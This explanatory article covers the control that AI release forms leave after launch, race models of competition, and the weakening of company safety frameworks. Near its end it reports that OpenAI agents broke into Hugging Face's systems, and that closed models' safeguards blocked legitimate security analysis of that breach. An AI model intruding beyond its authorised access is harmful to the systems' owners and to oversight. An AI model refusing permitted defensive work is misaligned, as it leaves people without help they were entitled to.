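# Regulating AI systems after release, and why commercial incentives make their spread hard to control

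## Forms of release and what each leaves under control

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) decide who outside the company may use each model and on what terms. They keep some models private, let the public use others through a website, and post others online for anyone to copy. A government that later wants to restrict a model, fix a fault in it or take it off the market has to rely on whatever control that decision left to the company or others. Developers have commercial reasons to release models early and widely, so regulators often get involved after companies have made these decisions.

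### How developers make a model and hand it over

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program that passes data through layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, recorded as a number called a weight. Training sets these weights. In the first and most expensive stage, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

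Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, and it needs much less computing power than the initial training. Developers use it to improve a model at a particular job, such as reading radiological images, and to train it to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can also use it to remove those refusals.

Finding the right numbers is therefore the expensive part. Once training ends, they are stored in a file that costs almost nothing to copy. The file is only part of the kind of product most people know. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. Someone who downloads a model's weights gets none of these additions unless they add them themselves.

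*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the usual choice between "open" and "closed" a false dichotomy. For questions of control, the levels can be grouped into four forms. A developer can keep a model for internal use. It can give vetted outsiders access, often as the first step of a staged release that admits larger groups over time. It can run a public hosted service that people use through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model through the API, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Or the developer can publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight, as with Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's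 R1, both from 2025.

The four most important powers after release are monitoring how people use the model, patching its faults, cutting off individual users, and recalling the model, which means withdrawing it from use altogether.

| Form of release | Monitoring use | Patching | Cutting off one user | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes; no outside user loses anything |
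| Vetted access through the developer's servers | Yes, and the developer knows who the users are | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes | Yes; few users to disrupt |
| Public hosted service | Yes, but with a narrow view of what customers do with the output | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes, though a banned user may try to open another account | Yes, at a cost to everyone who has built on the model |
| Downloadable weights | No | Only for users who choose to install the new version | No | No; hosting sites can delete their own copies only |

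A "yes" here means only that the developer has the power, not that it will use it well. The first three rows also apply only while the weights stay where the developer put them. If a thief copied them, the model would move to the bottom row even though nobody had decided to release it. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025.

A developer can release the same model in more than one form. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a web application called DreamStudio and, as *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) points out, also for direct download. A user banned from DreamStudio could still have run a downloaded copy.

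In the bottom row, some of the control the developer loses passes to other people. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes open release as shifting oversight from the original developer to downstream organisations. A company that runs a downloaded model for its own customers can monitor and ban them, but nobody can monitor or ban a person who runs the model on private hardware. The largest models, though, take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which for now concentrates the risk of misuse at the frontier among well-resourced actors.

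Many developers attach a licence that forbids certain uses. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) doubt that such terms stop anyone who intends to break them, and cite allegations that Chinese military projects used Meta's models despite an explicit prohibition. They also distinguish open-weight from open-source models, which companies tend to conflate. A fully open-source release includes the training data and code, which most publishers of weights withhold. The difference matters little for control after release, because the weights alone are enough to run a model and change it.

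A developer can switch from hosting a model to publishing its weights at any time, but cannot switch back, because it cannot recall the copies others have downloaded.

### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can change it easily but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

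According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, a young technology keeps changing, and its effects show only once people have deployed it at scale and adjusted their lives to it. By then, companies, workers and customers have an interest in keeping it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) reports that AI deployment has moved faster than policy, and that many risks have become apparent only after wide deployment. Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

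The second half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology is hard to control once it is widely used, applies differently to AI depending on the form of release. The owner of a hosted model can technically switch it off in an afternoon, but the number of people this would hurt grows over time. This is entrenchment as Collingridge meant it, and a determined government can accept that harm. Once a model's weights are published, however, no government can recall all the copies, whatever harm it is willing to accept.

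The dilemma is a tendency with many historical exceptions. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points to the last few decades of environmental and safety regulation in rich democracies. Regulation did eventually reduce pollution from cars, though only after millions of dirty ones had reached the roads. Civil aviation and nuclear power turned out far safer than critics in the 1970s expected, partly because the danger is confined to relatively few facilities, or to highly standardised designs, under technically competent operators. A handful of companies running hosted models from their own data centres are in a somewhat similar position, unlike thousands of unknown people running downloaded copies.

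According to the same article, regulators have handled three kinds of technology worst: those that cause harm through newly discovered mechanisms, those whose risks depend heavily on how people respond to them, and those with diffuse and weakly defined capabilities. General-purpose AI arguably belongs in all three groups. In the article, late control also counts as a success only if the damage does not become irreversible in the meantime.

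*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable. He advised favouring decisions that people can correct later, keeping several technical options open, and managing entrenchment before it sets in. Staged release follows this advice closely, since the developer can stop at each step. Open weights follow it only in part. They reduce dependence on a few large suppliers, which fits his view, reported by Genus and Stirling, that many small units of production leave a society more room to manoeuvre than a few very large ones. But the decision to publish a particular set of weights is extremely hard to correct.

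### Containment

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now heads Microsoft AI, calls the larger goal "containment" in *The Coming Wave* (2023), a book he wrote with Michael Bhaskar. Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) notes that the word once referred to the American policy of limiting Soviet expansion. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, an excerpt from the book, Suleyman (2023) defines containment as an "interlocking set of technical, social, and legal mechanisms" that constrain and control a technology at every level. He has guardrails in mind more than total isolation, though he allows that rogue software or pathogens might require isolation. For a single AI model, containment means, more narrowly, governance that tries to limit who can obtain or use a capability.

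Suleyman argues that containment looks impossible but must be possible. It looks impossible, he says, because the financial rewards for pressing on are immense and every state wants to lead in the technologies it also wants to restrain. He writes that regulation does not remove this strategic pressure or stop determined criminals or accidents. He offers a set of questions for judging how hard a technology is to contain, and most of them suggest that AI is hard to contain. It serves many purposes, consists more of information than of matter, and gives a large advantage to whoever is ahead. By contrast, governments could ban CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, partly because cheaper and safer substitutes existed. He is more hopeful about containing AI in the near term because advanced chips need rare machines, materials and skills.

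The second claim is that containment must be possible, which Suleyman holds because the alternative is a future nobody wants. That is a reason to try hard, but it isn't evidence that trying will work. He acknowledges this when he writes that no one yet has a plan.

Suleyman's own proposals, in the book's last chapter, "Ten Steps Toward Containment", include a large programme of safety research, audits, measures to buy time such as export controls, governments building technology themselves, a treaty modelled on nuclear treaties, and a popular movement. In their review, *AI's Wave* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs found many of these naive. Their most telling complaint is about who would carry them out. The "we" who must act is variously the authors, AI researchers, the West and all of humanity, and the reviewers doubt that any nation or international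 body could detect and prevent dangerous development worldwide. Suleyman concedes in the book that no such "we" exists and proposes to build one. Brad Worley, a US Air Force captain, judged most of the steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" in his review, *The Coming Wave* (Strategic Studies Quarterly), and thought they were better as a starting point for discussion. Diplomatic Courier's *Keeping AIs in Their Box* called them generally sensible.

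These verdicts are compatible. Audits and export controls are sensible and specific enough for a government to begin on, but the ten steps don't specify what authority would make a reluctant company or a rival state comply. Suleyman's later essay for his employer, Microsoft AI, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, extends the demand to every laboratory, start-up and government, all of which would have to work at containment permanently. The essay doesn't specify that authority either, and Suleyman writes that he has met nobody with a reassuring answer as to how this would be done.

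### Marginal risk and the benefits of open weights

Containment has drawbacks, and whether they are justified depends partly on how much danger a particular release adds. Researchers call this marginal risk, meaning the risk beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. For example, if criminals can already download three models that write convincing scam emails, publishing a fourth that writes them equally well adds little risk, however much harm scams do. If the only comparable models are hosted ones whose owners ban scammers, publishing the same model lets the banned scammers generate these emails again, so the marginal risk is higher.

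Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a framework for such comparisons and applied it to misuses including cyberattacks and bioweapons. They concluded that the research at the time could not establish how much open models added to the risk from earlier technologies. People on either side can misread this as evidence of safety or of danger. The conclusion is also dated, since Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

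The method also has a weakness that better data would not fix. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small increases in risk can compound. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 5 per cent over the level before, each may look acceptable alone, but together they raise it by 63 per cent. Bengio and colleagues warn of this compounding. Tse and colleagues argue that a developer should set a lower limit on dangerous capability for an open release than for a hosted one, because nobody can centrally monitor or block misuse of an open model after publication.

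Releasing a model's weights also has benefits that a hosted service can only partly supply. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so patient records never leave the building. Researchers who study the inner workings of models often need the weights, and outsiders who have them can check a developer's claims without its permission. Speakers of languages that large companies neglect can fine-tune a model for their own use at a small fraction of the cost of training one. Security teams can adapt a model to look for vulnerabilities in their own software without relying on an outside supplier. Kapoor and colleagues also list competition and a wider distribution of the power to decide how AI behaves among the benefits.

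Nobody has measured these gains well. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of open-weight AI, so they had to draw on evidence from related fields, such as a European Commission estimate that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's economy. They also cite the software platform GitHub, which counted nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, though this count is better evidence of activity than of value.

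Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models, cite the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues for the view that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. The report says this only of models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, and even then the answer depends on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. For the most capable models, it leaves the balance open. A government that forbids publication of such a model can still ask the developer to give auditors full access and researchers a hosted version, but a hospital would have to send its records to someone else's servers or do without the model.

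## Why companies release before the risks are settled

### What a week's delay costs

A company that has finished training a model can sell it now or test it for longer. Waiting costs sales, and some customers may move to a rival and stay there. In return the company lowers the chance of a serious accident or misuse, but it saves money only on the part of the damage it would have had to pay for. If it cares about nothing except profit, it will wait only when

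*fall in accident probability × damage × share of the damage the company bears*

is greater than the revenue and market share it loses.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied to list its shares in October 2026, and its disclosures allow a rough estimate of the cost of waiting. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports that its run-rate revenue, which projects recent revenue over a full year, rose from about $71 billion to about $81 billion in the month to the end of October. A run rate of $81 billion is $1.56 billion a week. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports actual revenue of $16.96 billion for July to September, or about $1.3 billion a week.

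Delaying one new model by a week would cost the company less than a week's revenue in immediate sales, because customers would keep paying for the existing models. But it could lose more than that afterwards if customers left, and in this market they might. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

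Suppose a week's delay costs a tenth of the ceiling, $156 million, and another week of testing would cut the chance of an accident that does $500 billion of damage from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Apart from the revenue, these numbers are invented for illustration. The extra week would prevent an expected $500 million of damage (0.001 × $500 billion). Whether the company waits depends on how much of that damage it would have to pay for.

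| Share of the damage the company bears | Expected saving to the company | If the delay costs $156 million | If the delay costs $1.56 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $25 million | Release now | Release now |
| 100% | $500 million | Wait | Release now |

If delay costs the lower amount, the company waits only if it would have to pay for at least 31 per cent of the damage. If delay costs the higher amount, it releases even if it would have to pay for all the damage. Releasing may still be right for society, since users also lose something while they wait. But a company will tend to give the cost of delay too much weight, because it counts revenue that moves to a rival, which isn't a loss to society.

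When a decision harms people other than the one who made it, economists call the harm a negative externality. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a car with faulty brakes, which can injure pedestrians. AI often harms outsiders in the same way. A court may buy software that predicts reoffending, but defendants suffer if the software is biased. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse to charge to a particular company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a typical market failure, because the cost of developing the product doesn't include much of the harm it does to society.

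A further problem, which stricter law cannot fully solve, is that a company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth. Anthropic is seeking a valuation of about $1 trillion. At that valuation, losing the entire company would cover only a fifth of the damage from a $5 trillion accident. With an accident of that size, the week of testing in the example above would save society an expected $5 billion but the company at most $1 billion. As Askell and colleagues point out, companies can be expected to give too little weight to catastrophes for this reason.

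The cost of a late launch is also easier to measure than the safety gained by delaying. A sales team can estimate that cost to within a reasonable range, but nobody knows whether another week of testing lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points or not at all. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic tells investors in its filing that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee it will get them right.

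Anthropic has committed to spending about $901 billion, nearly all of it on computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, or $1.36 billion a week, whether or not the company has a new model on sale. The Financial Times calculated that to earn a 20 per cent return on commitments of this size, Anthropic might need annual revenue of $602 billion, more than Alphabet or Apple takes in today. Mint's *Anthropic's $1 trillion AI bet*, which reports the figure, stresses that it is an illustration and not a forecast. The calculation treats money that Anthropic will spend over some 15 years as already invested. Still, a company with fixed costs on this scale has a strong reason to keep its chips in use by paying customers.

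### A model of the race

How much a delay costs a developer depends on what its rivals do. If every developer waited a week, each would lose some sales, but few would lose customers to one another. If only one waits, its rivals can sign up its customers, who may find it inconvenient to switch back. The rivals can then use the income to hire scarce researchers and rent scarce chips.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known formal treatment, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's safety level is also its probability of success, so a winner with a safety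 level of 0.4 has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards the rival, which ranges from 0 to 1. A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For companies, enmity could represent how much of the market a company would lose if its rival won.

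Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. Call the leader's safety *s*, the capability gap *g* and the enmity *e*. The follower has two options:

- It can stay behind. The leader then succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth 1 − *e* to the follower, so the follower expects *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can overtake by setting its own safety just below *s* − *g*. It then wins, and expects almost *s* − *g*.

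The follower stays behind as long as *s* − *g* is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *g*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = *g*/*e*, or *s* = 1 if *g*/*e* is larger than 1, which is the result in the paper.

If the gap is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader tried 0.6 instead, the follower could win with a safety level of almost 0.4, which beats the 0.3 it would expect from staying behind. If the gap is 0.6 and the enmity is 0.5, the formula gives 1.2, which exceeds the cap of 1, so the leader takes every precaution and the chance of disaster is zero. If there is no gap, neither team takes any precautions, however mild their enmity, provided it is above zero.

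Armstrong and colleagues then consider the average outcome when the teams' capabilities are assigned at random. The table applies their formulas to an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, a range in which cutting corners can matter more than capability.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, including its own | 60% | 84% |
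| Only its own capability | 82% | 89% |
| Every team's capability | 73% | 87% |

More teams generally mean more danger here, partly because the top two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than the teams in a two-team race. But extra teams can reduce the danger when skill counts for more and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

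The researchers were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that doesn't know it is in a close race has less reason to take risks. Whether it is safer for teams to know everything or only their own capability depends on the enmity between them. At maximum enmity, it is safer for teams to know only their own capability, but the table shows a case where it is safer for them to know everything.

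### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the race has a finish line, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that every precaution slows a team down. Teams choose once and cannot respond to each other as the race goes on. The model also leaves out customers, courts and regulators.

Askell and colleagues question whether the AI race has a finish line. Companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead, in which being first brings a temporary advantage or none. Companies that arrive late can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and in other industries they have often done better than the pioneers. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) adds that the winner may not take all if several developers reach advanced AI at about the same time, or if the capability leaks. Yeni Şafak reports that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long, which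 supports this view. A smaller reward for winning should give companies less reason to rush, but close competition gives them more, so a perpetual race isn't obviously safer.

Later work has also qualified the finding on information. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that revealing rivals' capabilities has opposing effects. Rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart, and public knowledge also keeps a team from cutting corners in the mistaken belief that it is behind. But rivals who learn that they are close have more reason to cut corners.

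*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, each slows down out of self-interest, and in between either outcome can last. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is nearly the reverse of the 2013 result, and the difference comes from whether firms can react to each other. The newer assumption seems more realistic for companies that release new models every few months, though they can observe only what their rivals choose to show.

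Economists disagree about whether a shared danger restrains companies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the pessimistic case. Normally, the worse a mistake would be, the more a company gains by waiting. But if a catastrophe would hit a company equally hard whoever caused it, the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice between moving first and being beaten, and only the fear of being beaten matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a shared danger can still restrain firms because pausing does some good. A firm that pauses can count on its rival also wanting to avoid disaster.

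Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the two incentives that this section began with, the externality and the competition for customers. Three companies decide how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. He starts from a scenario in which the race carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure he borrows from the forecasting group AI Futures Project and does not present as an estimate. The useful part is how the figure changes when he removes each incentive:

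| Incentives left in Gan's model | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both the externality and the contest for the commercial prize | 75% |
| The contest only (each company counts all the danger its own research adds) | 33% |
| The externality only (speed no longer helps win the prize) | 12% |
| Neither (one common rule on research for all companies) | 6% |

In this model, making companies bear the full cost of the danger they create greatly reduces the chance of catastrophe but still leaves it at 33 per cent, because each company would still gain by getting ahead. Gan also finds that one company slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. The sizes of these effects depend heavily on his inputs. He chose how hard the companies race, then calculated how strong the contest must be to explain it, so the table cannot show how strong the contest is in reality.

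There is a little evidence on how people actually behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), 341 participants played the role of companies. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which each player chooses every round between developing safely, which advances them by 1, and developing unsafely, which advances them by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and unsafe choices raise the chance that a player loses everything at the end. Participants often chose the unsafe option even when the maximum chance of losing everything was 90 per cent, and they were more likely to choose it when they had fallen behind. The loss falls entirely on the player who took the risk, so externalities can't explain the result. But the participants had no customers to disappoint, and people playing a short game may not behave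 like boards of directors.

### Why some companies give their weights away

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up the chance to charge everyone who uses them. Revenue from the model alone would not justify this, but the company can gain in other ways.

The most obvious reason is adoption. Developers can build on a downloaded model without worrying that its owner will raise the price or withdraw it, and each product they build makes the model more familiar to others. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, Alibaba's Qwen models had 151,448 derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, 2.6 times as many as Meta's. Permissive licences also encourage adoption. Among releases above 20 billion parameters (the numbers, mostly weights, that make up a model), 81 per cent of Chinese models came with one of two very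 permissive licences, compared with 29 per cent of American ones. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026, and American ones for 36.5 per cent.

Openness also helps a little-known company's reputation, since anyone can inspect and test its work. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, says openness has won Chinese developers trust and brand recognition around the world, at the cost of revenue.

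Other companies make their money from something that sells better when models are cheap, as ink sells better when printers are cheap. Economists call such products complements. Alibaba, for example, also sells cloud computing, and a customer who downloads a free model still needs computers to run it on. Anthropic, by contrast, has no cloud or advertising business and gets substantially all its revenue from AI, so publishing the weights of its best models would mean giving away what it sells.

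Publishing a model's weights also hurts rivals who charge for closed models. Any company with servers can then offer the published model, and competition between these hosts pushes its price down towards the cost of the computing. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, offers its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI cut its prices to a fifth of their previous level in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 per cent in September. Open models probably contributed to these cuts, but closed developers also compete with one another, and nobody has separated the causes. A company behind the leaders has the least to lose from publishing, because few people would have paid much for its weaker model anyway.

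However, the most widely used models do not always earn the most money. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, up from 13 per cent in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending.

Some customers choose open models because closed ones are too cautious for their needs. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face's security staff asked leading closed models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model running on their own servers. A developer that tightens its safeguards can therefore lose legitimate business.

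In theory, openness could slow the race. If every company in Gan's model published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of a common rule. Gan notes that real releases fall well short of this, because they come with a delay and companies keep part of their research private. The leading American laboratories don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear that competitors would catch up through distillation, which means training new models on the old ones' outputs.

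### Why governments share the incentive

Governments answer for the third parties whom companies can ignore, but they also compete with one another. If a country's AI companies fall behind, its economy and armed forces suffer, while much of the damage from an accident may occur abroad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that countries may face a trade-off between their own AI capabilities and safety measures that slow development, especially if they believe other countries are not taking similar measures. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. Askell and colleagues worry that countries may compete for AI companies by offering lighter rules, since the companies can move abroad fairly easily.

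China's leaders have had particular reasons to like open weights. Downloads spread Chinese technology around the world, even to customers who would hesitate to send their data to servers in China. The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, attributes part of the country's lead to state subsidies. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to "encourage open-source", as The Wire China reports, a day after Moonshot released a model that beat Anthropic's best on a popular coding leaderboard. In the same speech Xi also warned about the speed of AI's advance, and in October his government proposed export licences for the most capable Chinese models.

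The Manhattan Institute wants the United States to respond with more open releases. It argues that whoever supplies the models shapes what the world builds on them, and it would rather the supplier not be a company subject to Beijing's laws and content rules. Under its proposal, American laboratories would get protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The evaluations are a real safeguard, but the schedule would create new deadlines. If a model failed its evaluation just before one, the laboratory would have to decide whether to delay the release, as companies already do.

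Governments can also penalise a company for holding back. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, after the company refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models. Anthropic has said the label could put billions of dollars of revenue at risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. The dispute was about terms of use, not release dates, but other companies can see from it that refusing the government may lose them revenue.

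National rivalry does not always make states rush. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model rival states deciding whether to deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, that state holds off deploying unless it catches up. The paper also finds that making the technology safer brings less benefit than expected, because states respond by taking more risks with it.

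### When caution pays

The strongest reason to doubt this pessimistic account is that companies in other industries have the same incentives and mostly sell safe products. Drug companies gain enormously from reaching the market first, yet they don't compete by skipping trials. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have together made selling unsafe products expensive. In the terms used earlier, these companies bear a large share of the damage their products cause.

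Part of this already works for AI. If a coding assistant deletes a customer's files, the customer finds out within minutes and can switch to a rival the same day. This kind of safety is hard to tell apart from quality, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident. A good reputation also has commercial value. Safety is central to Anthropic's brand, and the company warns investors that failing to manage it could damage the whole business.

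These pressures work only if customers can see the danger and care about it. A company that buys a model to answer its emails has no practical way to check whether the same model would help a stranger make a biological weapon, and may not pay more for one that wouldn't. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that AI companies are neglecting necessary research on rare and catastrophic risks. Customers also learn from accidents only after they happen, which is too late if the first one is irreversible.

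These companies also have motives other than profit. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote, assume that profit is the only motive so that they can analyse the worst case, but they say they don't find this assumption plausible. Many employees care how their products affect other people. Some developers have paused work or delayed a model over safety concerns, though some have also weakened earlier pledges.

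Anthropic's S-1 filing shows that a company's good intentions have limits when it expects its rivals to keep going. In the filing, Yeni Şafak reports, Anthropic warns investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with those of less constrained rivals. Companies list even unlikely risks in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning alone is weak evidence. But after a close reading of the filing, the blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever others do, and will slow its development only if the rest of the industry slows too.

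## Company safety commitments under commercial pressure

If competition pushes companies to release models early, it should also push them to loosen any safety promise that would delay a release. Since 2023, many developers have put such promises in writing, in what are called frontier safety frameworks. A framework lists dangerous abilities that future models might have, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets out the safeguards the company will need before it proceeds. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic introduced the first framework and 11 other companies have adopted similar ones. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these frameworks.

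A company can rewrite its own safety framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the framework propose changes, and the board approves them. The company promises to publish each new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the central commitment, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's progress outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. The October 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

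Anthropic relaxed some details of its pledge before dropping the pledge itself. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six in October 2024, because the shorter interval had led its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its main security standard to withstand sophisticated insiders, on the grounds that few employees could steal a model and that the threats in question didn't depend much on theft. These reasons are technical and fairly plausible, and the changelog also lists some additions, such as new thresholds for models that speed up AI research.

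Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general pledge to pause, and this time Anthropic gave competition as the reason. The company argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. In its view, if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would no longer be able to do safety research on the most capable models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

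Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen", so as far as outsiders know, it didn't break the pledge to ship a particular model. It gave up the pledge because it expected that keeping it would eventually become too burdensome.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and these can differ widely. For example, once AI can automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic thinks every developer should be able to argue that even a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. For that stage, Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, monitor its AI development closely and publish reports, but it does not guarantee that level of protection. The company also sets public goals, which it says are "not hard commitments", and promises a report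 on the risks of its models every three to six months.

Some promises to delay survive, in an appendix about competitors.

| Situation | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | Yes, until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until its own precautions are at least as good |
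| One competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Not necessarily, though it will make a significant effort to match it |
| The race is close and at least one competitor lacks strong safeguards | No |

The appendix contains no promise about the last situation, where the race model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts the most danger. The promise to be careful when far ahead adds little, because the model predicts that a company with a large lead would be careful anyway.

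Gan's finding that a common rule works much better than restraint by one company gives Anthropic's argument some support. But any developer could make the same argument, and if each waits for all the others to prove that they are safe, none has to go first. The argument also depends on Anthropic's judgement that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, which the company has a commercial interest in believing. Anthropic itself says the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all the leading developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough.

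Critics have been more concerned with trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi says the commitments Anthropic abandoned include a promise not to move ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change and wasn't at the company when it made the original commitments, argues that the mistake was making such specific commitments and that aspirational goals work better. But a company can miss an aspirational goal without breaking its word, which makes the goal less useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on it.

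### Rival clauses and shorter tests in 2025

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has let the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly. This earlier provision is narrower than Anthropic's change because it applies only after a rival has released such a system. But once one company lowers its safeguards, others could cite that as a reason to lower theirs.

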